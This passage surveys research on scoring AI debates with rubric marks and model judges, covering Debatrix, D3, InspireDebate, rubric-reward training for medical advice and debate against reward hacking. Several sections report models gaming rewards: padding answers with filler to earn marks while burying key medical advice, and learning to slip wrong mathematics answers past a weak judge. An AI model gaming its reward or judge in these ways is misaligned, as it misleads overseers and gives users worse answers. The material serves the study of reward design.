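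Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 for accurate facts and 0.6 for inaccurate ones, but 0.95 for valid logic and 0.05 for invalid logic. Logic then moves the average three times as much as facts do. Converting every score to a pass or a fail would remove this difference but produce many ties.

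### Debatrix: one speech and one dimension at a time

In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) built an early model judge that analyzes a debate's arguments, sources and language separately, then merges the three analyses into a verdict. (This is a different Liang from the one behind the "tit for tat" debates.) For each analysis, the judge reads one speech at a time and takes notes, which it rereads with the next speech.

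The judge ran on GPT-3.5. One test used 100 written debates from the website DebateArt, where users vote on the winner and arguments have a weight of 3, while sources and language have a weight of 2 each. Another used transcripts of 22 championship debates between four teams. For the online debates, the table gives the typical distance from the users' verdict on a scale where 0 is a win for one side, 50 is a tie and 100 is a win for the other. The last row, calculated from the published distribution of winners, shows what a judge could achieve without reading the debates.

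| Judge | Error on online debates | Correct on championship debates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, whole debate at once | 50.0 | 0% |
| GPT-4, whole debate at once | 44.8 | 35% |
| Debatrix with GPT-3.5 | 42.2 | 52% |
| Always a tie, or a random team | 48.2 | 43% |

Random guessing does so well on the championship debates because 16 of the 22 had two winning teams. A judge that always named the second team to speak would have been right 16 times out of 22. Debatrix therefore improved GPT-3.5 greatly without making it a good judge. GPT-4 did worse than guessing, mainly because it chose the last team to speak in 56 of 66 attempts.

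On the online debates, scoring the dimensions separately was enough on its own to cut GPT-3.5's error from 50.0 to 44.9, while reading speech by speech alone cut it only to 48.6. This is some evidence for scoring facts, logic and analysis in separate readings, though GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

### A judge who scores and a jury that decides

Marks can also guide the debaters without deciding the result. Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, modelled their system on a courtroom. Advocates defend two rival chatbot answers. A judge scores each side from 1 to 20 on six criteria:

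- relevance
- accuracy and sources
- depth
- clarity
- strength of reasoning
- replies to the opponent

The judge adds up the six marks. In the version with several rounds, the advocates use the judge's feedback to improve their arguments. A jury then reads the transcript and votes. Each juror plays a character, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. The judge's total is used only to break a tie, which should be rare with five jurors.

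With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, the one-round version of D3 agreed with human preferences 85.1% of the time on a set of chatbot conversations, and the version with several rounds agreed 86.3% of the time. The figure for a single GPT-4-Turbo judge was 72.5%. D3 was more accurate but used more tokens per comparison, 3,050 with one round and 4,650 with several, compared with 850 for the single judge.

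Most of the gain came from adding jurors. Going from one juror to five raised agreement from 72.5% to 81.3%, and giving the jurors characters raised it to 85.1%. The single judge also scored 72.5%. Either the debate added nothing when only one juror read it, or the one-juror row is the single judge, in which case the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of debate. The gain also depended on the model, and with Llama 3 70B as the evaluator, D3 beat a single judge by only 5.6 points.

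### When easy marks pay for a missed decision

Training puts more pressure on a scoring rule than a single verdict does, because it steers the model towards whatever earns marks most cheaply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this with medical advice. A model judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum. The researchers also scored the answers on criteria that doctors had written and that played no part in training:

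| Qwen3-4B | Score on the usual criteria | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training the model on the weighted sum made its answers four times as long, and they often buried the main advice. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

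The fault was visible in the reward before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% didn't improve their score on the doctors' criteria, so length alone wasn't the problem.

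The grouped version combines multiplication with addition. A group of related criteria earns points only if the answer meets all of them, and a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care, cancels the group's points. The reward is the weighted sum of the groups' points. This reward recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, so the model still gave less appropriate advice than before training.

Asking the judge for one overall score did about as well, recovering nearly 40% of the loss. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had proposed this to avoid choosing weights by hand, but the weights are then whatever the judge happens to use. Weighted sums don't always do such damage. For dialogue and creative writing, two model judges preferred the answers of the model trained on a weighted sum.

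*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a less drastic rule than "any false claim loses" for questions about images. It labels each criterion essential or additional. The reward is 0 if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or earns only partial credit on two essential criteria. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum.

If facts and validity were essential in the screening debate, Ada would get 0 for her invalid step. Ben would keep his 0.58, because his only partial score is the 0.5 for facts. If analysis were essential too, both would get 0. Models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than models rewarded only for correct final answers. But Yu and colleagues also changed several other parts of the training, so the rule may not have caused the improvement.

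Multiplying the three scores is a poor choice for training. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that rewards should differ whenever answers differ in quality, and should preserve partial credit. If Ada wrote eight speeches with the same invalid step, multiplication would give all eight 0, even if some had much better facts, and she could learn nothing from the differences. Averaging the scores would avoid this, and an added penalty for a few serious faults would stop debaters from offsetting them with higher scores elsewhere.

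A weighted sum also treats the criteria as unrelated, which *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes. A debater who answers an objection with an invented study would lose marks for facts but could still earn marks for replying.

### InspireDebate: training debaters on six marks

InspireDebate, the system from Wang and colleagues, includes both a way to score debates and a way to train debaters on the scores. A model judge gives each side four marks between 0 and 1, averaged over the rounds:

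- emotional appeal, or whether the speech wins approval or moves the audience
- clarity
- arrangement, or whether the order of the points helps
- relevance to the topic

The other two marks are shares, counted over all rounds:

fact score = factual claims judged true / all factual claims

logic score = conclusions that follow from the premises / all conclusions

The system checks facts with a version of SAFE, the automatic claim checker from Wei and colleagues. If the web search finds nothing, the model relies on its training. Claims it can't settle count against the debater.

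To score the logic, a model translates the speech into formal notation and determines what follows, without a separate prover. A worked example shows that this check can be lenient. The speech argues that schools should ban junk food because it harms health. The translation adds a premise that anything causing health issues should be banned, which makes the argument valid but would also justify banning alcohol. The model then accepts a second argument for the ban, whose only premise is that schools are responsible for promoting health.

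The published totals match a plain average of the six marks, so facts and logic make up a third of the total. Ada has 1 point for facts and logic together and Ben has 1.5. She would still beat him if her other four marks averaged more than 0.125 higher than his.

The training has three stages, and the trained debaters also search the web for evidence during their debates:

1. GPT-4o writes example arguments, with their reasoning, on 100 topics, and a small open model learns to imitate them. This also overcomes refusals, since Llama 3.1 8B had declined to argue for abandoning marriage.
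2. The model debates both sides of 510 other topics, and the scoring system ranks its speeches.
3. For pairs of speeches, training makes the one with the higher score more likely and the one with the lower score less likely.

The last stage uses direct preference optimization, which increases the quantity

log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)).

Here p is the model's current probability of writing a speech and p₀ is its probability before this stage. The quantity starts at 0. If training doubles the probability of the better speech and halves the probability of the worse one, the quantity rises to log 4.

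These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 new topics. Every row after the first includes imitation and web search:

| Version | Four style and relevance marks | Facts and logic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.366 | 0.448 | 0.393 |
| Imitation and web search only | 0.652 | 0.643 | 0.649 |
| Trained on all six marks | 0.746 | 0.704 | 0.732 |
| Trained on emotional appeal alone | 0.670 | 0.650 | 0.663 |
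| Trained on facts alone | 0.563 | 0.615 | 0.580 |
| Trained on logic alone | 0.485 | 0.655 | 0.542 |

The total rose by 0.339, but imitation and web search account for 0.256 of that. Training on the marks added the remaining 0.083.

Training on facts alone made the debater worse than skipping this stage, even on the combined mark for facts and logic. Training on emotional appeal gave a slightly higher mark for facts and logic than training on facts did. Wang and colleagues write that combined marks or the fact and logic marks brought the largest improvements, but their figures support this only for the combination. The differences are small and may be due to chance, or the fact marks may have been too unreliable to learn from. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.23, the lowest of the six, while logic had 0.34 and emotional appeal 0.45. The low correlation could also mean that the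 human raters paid little attention to facts.

The six marks combined had a correlation of 0.64 with people's judgments, against 0.39 for Debatrix. People also rated the trained Llama far above the original, at 0.737 against 0.383, so the improvement wasn't limited to scores from the system used to train it. The debaters learned to argue in a way that both people and the scoring system rated highly. But topics such as whether to abandon marriage have no established right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the debaters would help a judge reach correct answers.

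### Do high marks go with correct answers?

In theory, perfect scores for facts and logic can guarantee a correct answer, because the argument is then sound. This holds only if the judge is right about both, and there is no guarantee once either score falls below 1. Ben's average of 0.58 doesn't mean his answer has a 58% chance of being correct.

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the connection. In their debates, a Constructor argues for a position and an Auditor looks for errors and gaps in the argument. A third model reads both and gives the final answer. A separate judge then gives the Constructor and the Auditor 1 to 3 points each for following instructions, justifying claims and citing specific evidence.

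The judge also raises a flag for a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction. The total is the sum of the three marks, from 3 to 9, or 0 if the judge raises the flag. This prevents a debater from offsetting invented evidence with good marks elsewhere, but it makes the total depend heavily on one yes-or-no decision. Ben would get 0 if the judge treated his 2% as invented evidence, but might get 7 if the judge treated it as a slip.

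Keramati and colleagues compared these marks with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its own words as it wrote. They used AUROC to test whether confidence could reveal the flagged failures. AUROC is the chance that the confidence measure picks out the flagged response from a random pair of one flagged and one unflagged response. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

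| | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for critical failures | 0.804 | 0.634 |
| Average correlation between confidence and the judge's marks | 0.335 | 0.177 |

Confidence was therefore a fairly useful warning sign for the Constructor but a weak one for the Auditor. That weakness matters for training debaters, because baseless accusations from a critic are one of the main dangers. The figures are also biased upward, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising confidence and reported the best result for each role and criterion.

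The study was meant to cover essay scoring, mathematics and factual questions, but the paper reports results only for essay scoring. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the arguments and GPT-5-mini was the only judge. The paper doesn't report whether debates with higher marks led to more accurate final scores, so its results show only that a model's confidence is loosely related to the marks another model gives its reasoning.

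### Rewarding wins or rewarding marks

Separate marks give a debater more detailed feedback than a verdict does, but averaging them into one reward loses most of the detail. Ada's speech, for example, would get a reward of 0.42 with no explanation. But if all of Ada's attempts lose, an average still separates the better ones from the worse ones, which a win-or-loss reward can't do.

The reward for a debate can be split in proportion to the judge's votes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, used eight votes from a weak judge on whether a solution to a mathematics problem had the right final answer. If six votes favoured the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. When trained without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best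 accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer key. This worked only with a word limit on the critic, which otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length.

That reward has one target, the judge's opinion of the answer. Marks create several, and a debater can hit each of them without being right. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to add filler to earn marks for completeness. In the screening debate, a cautious debater could argue for test A like this:

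"Test B gives false alarms to 8% of healthy people and test A to 3%, so test A gives fewer false alarms."

The speech gets 1 for facts because they are correct, 1 for validity because the conclusion follows, and 0.25 for analysis. Its average of 0.75 is higher than Ada's and Ben's, although it says almost nothing. If a missed case is worse than 99 false alarms, the health service should choose test B, but the speech for test A would still get the same scores.

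A developer who wants correct answers could keep the judge's verdict on the answer as the main reward and use marks only to deduct points for faults that someone can check. Ben would then lose points for his 2% even if he won the debate, and no debater would gain by piling up safe statements. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on wins, one on marks and one on this mixture, then compare judge accuracy on questions with known answers. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the DeepMind researchers ran that comparison.
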